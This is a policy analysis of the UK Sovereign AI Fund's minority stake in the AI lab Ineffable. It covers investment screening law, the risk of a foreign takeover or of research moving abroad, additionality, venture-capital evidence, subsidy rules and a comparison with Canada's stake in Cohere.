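Each threshold counts separately, so a buyer that builds up its stake in stages may have to notify the government several times, as Shoosmiths' *The National Security and Investment Act 2021* explains. No investor could have passed 25 per cent through Ineffable's April round alone, because the new shares came to about 22 per cent in total.

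In 17 sensitive areas, including AI, a buyer must notify the government and wait for approval before crossing one of the thresholds for shares or votes. A deal completed without that approval is legally void. In other areas notification is voluntary, but ministers can "call in" a deal for a full review. They must do so within six months of learning of the deal and within five years of its completion.

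Burness Paull's *Flowchart National Security and Investment Act* sets out the timetable. After a notification, the government has 30 working days to decide whether to call in the deal. The full review takes up to 30 more, and ministers can extend it by 45. The whole process can last 105 working days, or about five months. Ministers can then approve the deal, attach conditions or block it. They can also unwind a completed deal.

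Under the AI definition that came into force in January 2022, a buyer must notify the government only if the company's AI work is for identification or tracking, advanced robotics or cyber security, according to the UK government's *National Security and Investment Act* guidance. A laboratory that trains an agent to make scientific discoveries may fall outside all three categories. But the guidance includes software that plans a robot's actions, so Ineffable could be covered if it intended its system to control physical machines.

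Ministers promised a new definition in March 2026, in their response to the consultation on the UK government's *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations*. It would cover companies that create or modify AI systems, which clearly includes Ineffable, and leave out most of those that only use them. Ministers intended to bring the legislation to Parliament later that year. The changes had not yet become law on 28 September, according to *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*, a commentary from the defence think tank RUSI. The 2022 definition therefore still applied, but a buyer in 2028 would probably face the new one.

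Screening rarely stops a deal. In 2025–26 the government called in 4.4 per cent of the notifications it reviewed, or about 54 of 1,220, and cleared the rest without further action, according to the Cabinet Office's *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth* (2026). That rate has barely changed in three years. Only one of the year's nine final orders blocked a deal, and the buyer in that case had Chinese backing. But American buyers also attract scrutiny, and 23 per cent of the deals called in had a buyer with links to the United States.

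Final orders can keep work in Britain. In 2025 the government required the buyer of Oxford Nanoscience, a maker of low-temperature research equipment, to maintain manufacturing and supply from the UK. RUSI lists similar orders for other companies and says the government's practical concerns go far beyond traditional national security. But each condition must address a security risk, so ministers cannot lawfully use the Act just to protect jobs or tax revenue.

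Since July 2026 the business department has housed the Investment Security Unit, which administers the Act, and probably also the Sovereign AI Unit. The same secretary of state could therefore both oversee a fund that would profit from a sale of Ineffable and decide whether the sale was safe. The law requires ministers to consider only the security risk, but the public would have more reason to trust the decision if the two units worked separately.

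### Golden shares

A golden share gives a government a veto over certain company decisions, however little of the company it otherwise owns. The British government holds one, with a face value of £1, in BAE Systems, the country's largest defence company. BAE's articles of association prevent any foreign shareholder, or group of foreign shareholders acting together, from controlling more than 15 per cent of the votes. They also require the chief executive to be a British citizen. BAE cannot change these rules without the government's consent.

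The government could set such terms because it had owned the company, then called British Aerospace, until privatising it in the 1980s. The state was one of Ineffable's smallest known investors, and Silver and his staff owned most of the company, so they would have had to agree to new articles of association. The private investors would probably have objected, because a limit on foreign ownership would have ruled out most of the buyers able to pay billions for the company.

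Nothing suggests that the government sought a golden share in Ineffable. Neither public investor mentioned one when it announced the deal, and the freedom of information replies that Darling reported suggest that the fund attached no conditions to its investments. Anyone can check Ineffable's articles at Companies House for a golden share, but a veto in a private shareholder agreement would not be public.

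### A $20 billion offer in 2028

Suppose that a large American technology company offers $20 billion for Ineffable in 2028. Suppose also that Ineffable has held two more funding rounds by then, that the new shares made up a fifth of the company after each round, and that the public investors bought none of them. The bank would own about 0.25 per cent of Ineffable, and the fund about 0.17 per cent if it had originally invested £10 million.

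The shareholders would decide first. If Silver still controlled most of the votes and accepted the offer, the public investors could not prevent the sale. They would receive about $84 million between them for shares that had cost $33.5 million. A right to match the buyer's offer would not help, because the fund would need about £15 billion, more than 25 times its enlarged budget of £560 million.

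The buyer would then notify the government. Going from no shares to all of them would cross every threshold, so under the new AI definition the buyer would need approval before completing the purchase. Under the old definition it might not have to notify, but it probably would anyway, because ministers could otherwise call in the deal up to six months after learning of it, when the buyer might already have paid. During a review, ministers can make an interim order forbidding the two companies from completing the sale or transferring code.

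Ministers would next have to identify a security risk, which would depend on what Ineffable had built by 2028. If its system could find serious weaknesses in software, or if the armed forces relied on it, ministers could argue that Britain had to keep guaranteed access to it. Their case would be weaker if the superlearner was still a research project.

The government would most likely approve a sale with conditions, because the buyer would come from a close ally and the government seldom blocks deals. Ministers might require the buyer to keep a research team in London, store a copy of the trained models in Britain and guarantee the British government access to them. The copy would be more useful than the guarantee, since the US government could order an American owner to cut off foreign users, as it temporarily did with Anthropic's most advanced models in June 2026. But a government worried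 about dependence on American technology could block the sale.

Ministers could also negotiate with a buyer. When SoftBank bought Arm in 2016, it gave legally binding undertakings to keep the headquarters in Cambridge and double the British workforce within five years. It did so under takeover rules for listed companies, which would not apply to Ineffable while it remained private. Ministers would need a separate contract, and the threat of a long security review might persuade the buyer to sign one. The Competition and Markets Authority might also investigate the takeover, but only for harm to competition.

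Even if ministers blocked the sale, they could not make Silver and his staff stay or force private investors to keep funding the company. The American company could hire the researchers instead. In 2024 Microsoft hired the leaders and most of the staff of Inflection, an American start-up, and paid to license its models without buying the company. The Competition and Markets Authority treated the arrangement as a merger and cleared it. Under the National Security and Investment Act, a similar licence might count as gaining control of an asset, but hiring people does not.

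### If the headquarters stays and the research leaves

A gradual move abroad would be harder to stop than a sale. Suppose nobody buys Ineffable and it keeps its London headquarters, but it opens a laboratory in California in 2028 and hires all its new researchers there. Within a few years, most of its scientists would work in the United States, while its lawyers, accountants and a small research group would remain in London.

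The public shareholders could not stop Ineffable from moving its scientific work abroad, since companies do not normally ask shareholders to vote on where to hire. A right of first refusal would apply only if Ineffable raised money, and even then it would only let the fund buy more shares. A golden share like the one in BAE would not help either, because it protects rules about who owns and runs the company, not where its scientists work.

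Ineffable might lose free computing time and visa refunds worth a few million pounds, which is little compared with the cost of a large laboratory. It might keep some of this support, because the London group would still do research in Britain.

Investment screening would mostly fail too, because no one would gain control of the company. Ministers could call in a transfer of existing source code or algorithms to another company for review, since both count as assets in the University of Cambridge's *NSI Act (National Security and Investment Act)* guidance. But notification is mandatory only for purchases of companies, so ministers might not learn of the transfer in time. If the California staff wrote new code for an American subsidiary, there would be no transfer to review.

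Ineffable could go further and put an American parent company above the British one, which start-ups call a "flip". The fund offers to pay the legal fees of overseas companies that flip the other way and become British, according to Travers Smith. The government could review Ineffable's flip because the new parent would acquire all of its shares, so an adviser who wanted to avoid a review would suggest opening a subsidiary instead.

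Ordinary tax law might be a larger obstacle to leaving Britain than anything the fund could do. If Ineffable transferred valuable inventions to an American subsidiary, Britain would normally tax it as though it had sold them at market value. On a gain of $4 billion, with no losses to set against it, corporation tax at 25 per cent would come to $1 billion. This could discourage Ineffable from moving its existing work abroad, but the tax would not apply to new inventions that the subsidiary made itself.

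The surest protection against the company quietly leaving Britain would be a promise in the investment contract, such as one to keep at least half of its researchers in the UK for ten years. Ineffable has announced no such promise.

### The argument over binding conditions

Stuart Lauchlan criticised the government in the technology publication diginomica for leaving winners of its procurement scheme free to sell abroad. His description of the scheme is accurate, since winners keep their intellectual property and Sovereign AI encourages them to sell what they develop. Selling products to foreign customers is part of the scheme's purpose and brings income to Britain. The country would lose more if a company sold itself to a foreign owner, which the scheme's published terms also do not rule out.

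On the public evidence, the criticism also holds for the equity deals. Sovereign AI expects the companies it invests in to comply with the law, including copyright law, but it has published no similar expectation about where they do their research. The contracts with Ineffable are secret, so they could contain a commitment on this. Equity is better for taxpayers than procurement in one way, because the state would receive part of the price as a shareholder if the company were sold abroad, whereas it gets nothing from the sale of a supplier.

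Defenders of the fund can reply that binding terms would drive away founders and other investors. A ban on foreign buyers would lower the price all shareholders could get, including employees paid partly in shares. Silver had more than $1 billion of private money available and could have refused the state's. Companies with no other source of money would be the most willing to accept a ban, so the fund might end up with weaker investments. A ban would also conflict with the fund's policy of investing on market terms.

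This reply is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. TheCityUK, a lobby group for financial services, says in *How UK government can help guide investors through the investment screening system* that investors who do not know which deals the government may review "risk being put off" investing in the UK. Its complaint is about unclear rules, whereas investors can read a written condition before they buy and adjust the price they offer. Bristows noted in April that other national funds often ask companies to keep their research in the country.

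The fund could also set conditions weaker than a ban, such as notice before a company moves its headquarters, or repayment of the value of its computing time and visas if most of its research jobs leave Britain within five years. Silver would have had little reason to refuse such terms, but a repayment of a few million pounds would not keep a $20 billion company in the country. A condition strong enough to do so might well have kept the state out of the round.

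## Whether public money was needed

Ineffable would almost certainly have raised its money without the state. If the Sovereign AI Fund kept to its usual limit of £10 million, it and the British Business Bank together supplied no more than $33.5 million of the $1.1 billion round, and private investors supplied about 97 per cent or more. Economists call the difference public money makes "additionality", and for Ineffable's finances it was close to zero. The investment could still be worthwhile if it changed something else or earned a good return.

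### The case for investing

Ministers have not set out their argument step by step, but their speeches and press releases imply four premises:

1. A leading AI company brings wide benefits to the country it works in.
2. Private investors undervalue those benefits because they earn nothing from them.
3. A public stake makes the company more likely to stay.
4. Taxpayers share in the gain if the company succeeds.

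Other firms can copy an invention or learn from it without paying. *The Effects of Government-Sponsored Venture Capital* (Brander, Du and Hellmann, 2010) gives this as one reason why markets alone may produce too little innovation. But knowledge crosses borders easily, and researchers in California can read a London company's paper as soon as researchers in Cambridge can. The benefits that stay local come mostly from people, who often change jobs or start companies near where they already live. Even so, Britain gains little when Ineffable hires people who already work at DeepMind in London.

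A company that private investors undervalue would normally struggle to raise enough money. Quas (2022), of the University of Milan, describes government venture capital as a way to fund innovative start-ups that are short of capital. Ineffable, however, had just raised the largest seed round in European history. Supporters can answer that investors value the company highly but undervalue its location in Britain. Sequoia would earn as much from a successful laboratory in San Francisco as from one in London, so it has no financial reason to keep Ineffable in Britain. This answer is sound, but the case for public money then depends on whether a public stake keeps the company there.

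The government's stake of under 1 per cent is too small to block a move abroad, and Ineffable has made no known promise to stay. Supporters of the investment therefore have to rely on goodwill to keep the company in the UK. Silver had already chosen London, and owning shares gives the government an extra reason to help him when he needs visas or computing time. But the Sovereign AI Unit can help companies without owning shares in them, as it did when it gave computing time to six others at its launch.

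The argument that taxpayers would share in any gain is the easiest to defend, because it holds whether or not the company needed the money. But it is a weak reason to choose Ineffable in particular, since the state could earn a return on shares in any good company, British or foreign. Venture returns are also slow. The British Business Bank's *UK Venture Capital Financial Returns 2024* draws on data from 241 UK funds. Funds that started between 2002 and 2019 had produced £1.87 for every pound paid in, slightly less than the $2.01 per dollar produced by American funds. Only 72p of the £1.87 was cash, and the rest was the estimated value of shares the funds still held. Supporters can reply that the state gives these companies computing time and trained researchers anyway, and without shares it would get back only taxes.

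### What else the money may have bought

The state may have added less than 3 per cent to Ineffable's funds. Popular rounds often attract more buyers than there are shares. If this one did, the two public bodies took shares that another investor would have bought at the same price, and Ineffable would have raised just as much without them.

The purchase may have sent a signal to other founders. Joining a famous round introduced the fund, then less than two weeks old, to ambitious researchers and to the firms that lead such rounds. One of those firms, Lightspeed, invested alongside the fund and the bank again that November, in Fractile, though it might have done so anyway. The signal would matter most if it persuaded founders who had planned to leave the country to stay, but nobody appears to have published evidence of that.

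The investment may also have given the government useful information. If the two public investors receive regular reports as shareholders, they would learn what a frontier laboratory pays for computing and researchers, which would help officials plan public supercomputers. But the government can also learn about AI companies without owning shares in them, as its AI Security Institute has done by testing American companies' models.

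A small early stake can also lead to a larger one. In September 2025 the Business Development Bank of Canada, a state bank, and a private firm together committed $100 million to the Toronto AI company Cohere, at a valuation of about $7 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Backed Cohere Valued at $7 Billion as Capital Flows In* (2025). Thirteen months later, Canada's government promised more than ten times as much. The Sovereign AI Fund could not do the same, because an investment that large would exceed its whole budget. Investing in Ineffable's later rounds would let it do little more than keep a small percentage of the company.

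The government plans to judge the fund partly by how much private capital it attracts. If counted carelessly, that total would include the $1 billion or more that private investors put into Ineffable. It would be fairer to compare companies the fund backed with similar ones it narrowly rejected, and to check after a few years where each does its research and how much it has raised. The fund has made seven investments so far, which is too few for this comparison.

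The British Business Bank's published returns do not show whether the companies it funds would have found the money elsewhere either. The bank reported that, among funds started between 2013 and 2022, those backed by British Patient Capital, the subsidiary that invested in Ineffable, had paid out 20p for every pound invested, compared with 19p across the wider market. This suggests only that the subsidiary chooses funds about as well as other investors do. Public money is more likely to be decisive for university spinouts, which may have only one or two interested investors. The bank supported almost a quarter of spinout deals between 2022 and 2024.

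### What research on public venture capital has found

Small public stakes have a fairly good record, but mostly when private managers run the fund. Brander, Du and Hellmann studied 21,852 companies in 25 countries that received their first venture capital between 2000 and 2008. They counted a company as a success if it listed on a stock exchange or another company bought it, unless they knew the price was less than investors had put in. Of the companies with some government money, 18.9 per cent succeeded, compared with 15.3 per cent of those with only private money.

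After adjusting for country, industry and other differences, Brander and colleagues found that companies did best when governments supplied less than a third of their venture funding. Companies did worse than purely private ones when governments supplied most but not all of the money. To check whether public funds had simply chosen better companies, the researchers also estimated the effect using the amount of government venture money available in each country and year, which no single company could influence. The pattern remained, although they warned that they had no true natural experiment.

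The benefit came from private funds that governments supported, for example with tax credits or matching money. The estimates imply that a company with a 15 per cent chance of success would have about a 20 per cent chance after a minority investment from such a fund. With a government-owned fund, the chance would be only about 16 per cent, an increase too small to distinguish from zero. The government owns both the Sovereign AI Fund and the British Business Bank.

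These estimates are a poor guide to Ineffable. The researchers excluded companies that had received more than $1 billion of investment, so they would have left Ineffable out. They also counted a sale to a foreign buyer as a success, though it could be a failure for a policy meant to keep companies in Britain.

In the published version of the study, Brander, Du and Hellmann (2015) found that companies with both public and private investors raised more money in total, and that this extra money accounted for most of their greater success. Public funds also seemed mainly to add to private investment rather than displace it. Ineffable raised at most 3 per cent more because of the state, so it can hardly have benefited in this way.

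European evidence is less favourable to direct public investment. *The performance of government-backed venture capital investments* (2025) covers more than 20,000 deals between 2000 and 2018. Public investors that bought shares directly did consistently worse than private ones, apparently because they had less useful networks of investors. Public money invested through other funds did better, but only because the state had picked good funds. The network problem hardly applies to Ineffable, because the state invested alongside some of the best-connected firms in the industry.

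An OECD working paper, *What is the role of Government Venture Capital for innovation‑driven entrepreneurship?*, also found that government-backed companies were riskier and did worse, but that the gap was much smaller when private investors took part. It concludes that public funds can direct money to companies that others overlook, but Ineffable was not one of them.

All these results are averages over very different programmes. *Governmental venture capital policies are not all alike* (Testa, Quas and Compañó, 2024) compares the design of such programmes in 11 European countries. The averages give no reason to think that the state's investment harmed Ineffable, and little reason to think that it helped.

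### Subsidy law and market terms

The Subsidy Control Act 2022 limits how British public bodies can support businesses. It replaced the European Union's state aid rules after Brexit. Support counts as a subsidy only if it meets four conditions:

- a public authority gives it from public resources;
- it gives a business an economic advantage;
- it favours some businesses over others;
- it could affect competition or investment within the UK, or trade or investment with other countries.

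Whether a share purchase counts as a subsidy usually depends on whether it gives the company an economic advantage. It gives none if the company could have got equally good terms on the market, so officials ask whether a commercial investor would have made the same deal, a test known as the commercial market operator principle. Sovereign AI advertises its investment with the slogan "Market terms. Market speed." If the state bought the same shares as Sequoia and Lightspeed, at the same time and price, that is about the best evidence available that its terms were commercial.

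Under the Subsidy Control Act 2022, a public body must assess a subsidy against seven principles before giving it. The subsidy must lead the company to do something it would not otherwise do, and should not normally pay for costs the company would have covered anyway. An investment in Ineffable would have had difficulty passing this test of additionality, but the test does not apply to a purchase on market terms. The abundance of private money made it easier to defend the deal legally as a purchase on those terms, but it also weakened the policy case for using public money.

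Free computing time, by contrast, probably does count as a subsidy, because a start-up could not get it on the market. A cloud company would charge for a million processor-hours. The government would therefore have to justify giving them away under the principles.

The Act does not stop the government from attaching conditions to its shares. A duty to keep research in Britain makes the deal worse for the company, so it gives the company no advantage. But Silver could get the same money from private investors without the duty, so he would probably want something in return, such as a higher price per share. If the state paid more than Sequoia for the same shares, it might be giving a subsidy.

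The government could openly pay Ineffable for a binding promise to keep its laboratory in Britain and justify the payment as a subsidy. The payment would have a better claim to additionality than the shares do, because it would change the company's behaviour. But it would take longer to arrange, and a competitor could challenge it before the Competition Appeal Tribunal, so it is poorly suited to a fund that promises founders speed.

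### Canada's stake in Cohere

Canada's government says it has combined commercial terms with public conditions. On 29 October 2026 the prime minister, Mark Carney, announced an investment of up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere, which builds AI systems for businesses and governments. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026), this is "a commercial investment" beside private investors, including Nvidia. In return, Cohere will:

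- keep its incorporation and headquarters in Canada;
- create at least 1,000 technical jobs there by 2030;
- commit at least C$1.7 billion to additional computing infrastructure in Canada by the same year;
- invest in Canadian research partnerships;
- keep working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

The Canadian government will pay in stages and receive regular reports on these commitments. It could presumably withhold later payments if Cohere broke them. *Why Canada's Cohere stake has struck a nerve* (Scott, 2026) reports that venture investors were still asking which milestones Cohere had to meet and what control the government would have.

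Canada's investment in Cohere is worth about US$1.14 billion, according to *Canada invests CAD1.6 billion in Cohere to build AI independence* (Chang, 2026). That is slightly more than Ineffable raised from all its investors. Cohere aims to raise C$7 billion at a valuation of C$35.7 billion, according to *'Frontier fatalism'* (Dina, 2026). The table assumes that this valuation includes the new money. If it does not, Canada's share of the company would be about 3.7 per cent.

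| | UK and Ineffable | Canada and Cohere |
|---|---|---|
| Public money | probably up to $33.5 million | up to $1.14 billion |
| Share of the round | about 3% at most | about 23% |
| Share of the company | under 1% | about 4.5% |
| Published commitment to stay | none | headquarters and incorporation |
| What the company sells | nothing yet | AI systems for businesses and governments |

The comparison with Cohere weakens the claim that private investors will not accept conditions about location, since Nvidia invested in both companies. But Canada offered almost a quarter of the money in Cohere's round and could expect something in return. A British investor with 3 per cent had much less to bargain with. Cohere also sells to governments that want AI under domestic control, so a promise to remain Canadian may help its business, whereas Ineffable has no such customers.

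It is too early to tell from the Cohere deal whether the conditions work, because the targets for jobs and computing run to 2030. The deal also does not show that Britain should have offered Ineffable a billion dollars, which private investors had already supplied.

Canada has also taken a much larger risk. Scott reports that the investment is probably the largest the federal government has made in the shares of a single private technology company, and that it has revived the argument over whether governments should pick winners. Canada's earlier record gives critics some support. In Brander and colleagues' data, more than half of the Canadian companies had government-sponsored investors, compared with about 3 per cent of those in the UK. *Government Sponsored versus Private Venture Capital* (Brander, Egan and Hellmann, 2008), an earlier study of Canada, found suggestive evidence that public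 funds had crowded out private money and had done less than private investors to help the companies they backed.

### The £20 billion letter

British technology executives asked for far more than £500 million in an open letter to Andy Burnham and Narayan in September 2026. They wanted at least £20 billion over five years, through public investment, purchase guarantees and co-investment (Woollacott, 2026, *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI*). The money would pay for computing, electricity, data centres and networks. Signatories included executives from BT, Leonardo and Hewlett Packard Enterprise. They also asked for a "Sovereign AI Capability Plan" within 90 days, by late December, and a ten-year strategy with cross-party support (Koopman, 2026, *'Resilience or reliance'*).

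The £20 billion request is 40 times the fund's original budget, but it is mainly for infrastructure, while the fund buys shares in companies. The £1.1 billion AI hardware plan of June 2026 is a closer match. It includes £750 million for a national supercomputer due to open in 2030, according to the University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI*. The request is about 18 times the size of that plan, which suggests that public computing in Britain falls far short of what these companies want, but is not evidence that the state should buy more shares. An extra £20 billion would not have changed Ineffable's seed round, though it might eventually have given the company a British alternative to Google's machines.

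Some of the companies behind the letter would profit from such a programme, since they sell networks, computers or technology services. Cosine, which coordinated the letter, already receives support from the Sovereign AI programme for its own model.

Mike Dixon, a Liberal Democrat peer, told the House of Lords that the largest AI companies were spending about £500 billion on AI in 2026 and that British public spending would be roughly 0.3 per cent of that, Computer Weekly reported. No plausible increase would close that gap, so Britain has to choose a few areas. The Bennett School (2025), a public policy school at the University of Cambridge, reached the same view about an earlier £2 billion AI budget and recommended that the government become an anchor customer for British AI. Government orders would help companies such as Cosine but not Ineffable, which has nothing to sell.

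### Picking winners at a high price

In backing Ineffable, officials followed the venture firms Sequoia and Lightspeed rather than picking a winner themselves, which critics doubt they can do. Startup Genome, which studies start-up economies, reports that government programmes tended to target industries where venture firms were investing more.

Britain's older schemes, the Enterprise Investment Scheme and Venture Capital Trusts, give private investors tax relief on shares they choose themselves. Both date from the mid-1990s, according to the OECD's *Benchmarking government support for venture capital*. Governments have since moved further towards indirect investment, while directing more money to strategic technologies, according to the OECD's *Leveraging venture capital for SMEs*. The Sovereign AI Fund also focuses on a strategic technology, but it buys shares directly.

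Large state funds can also affect companies they never invest in. In China, they increased early-stage investment but drew capital into favoured industries and discouraged new companies overall, according to ECGI's *The hidden tradeoff in public venture capital*. *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* also links the growth of these funds to fewer new companies, but finds that the new ones were better and that private venture investment rose. The British fund is probably too small to have these effects on the AI industry.

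The small sum is a better defence of the Ineffable deal than the choice of company. If the fund invested £10 million, a total loss would be 2 per cent of its original budget. Another investment of the same size would make up for that loss if it doubled in value. Venture funds expect such losses, and a fund that avoided every company without a product would miss some of the biggest successes.

But this argument works best for companies that are valued low, and Ineffable's price already reflected much of the hope that it would be one of the rare successes. If two later rounds each diluted the fund's stake by a fifth, Ineffable would have to be worth about $80 billion for the fund to make ten times its money. With the same dilution, a start-up valued at $50 million would have to reach only about $0.8 billion for the same return.

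The fund could instead have split the £10 million into investments of £2 million in five young companies without famous founders. Those companies would probably have failed more often, but £2 million could have made the fund the main investor in each, and some might not have started without the money.
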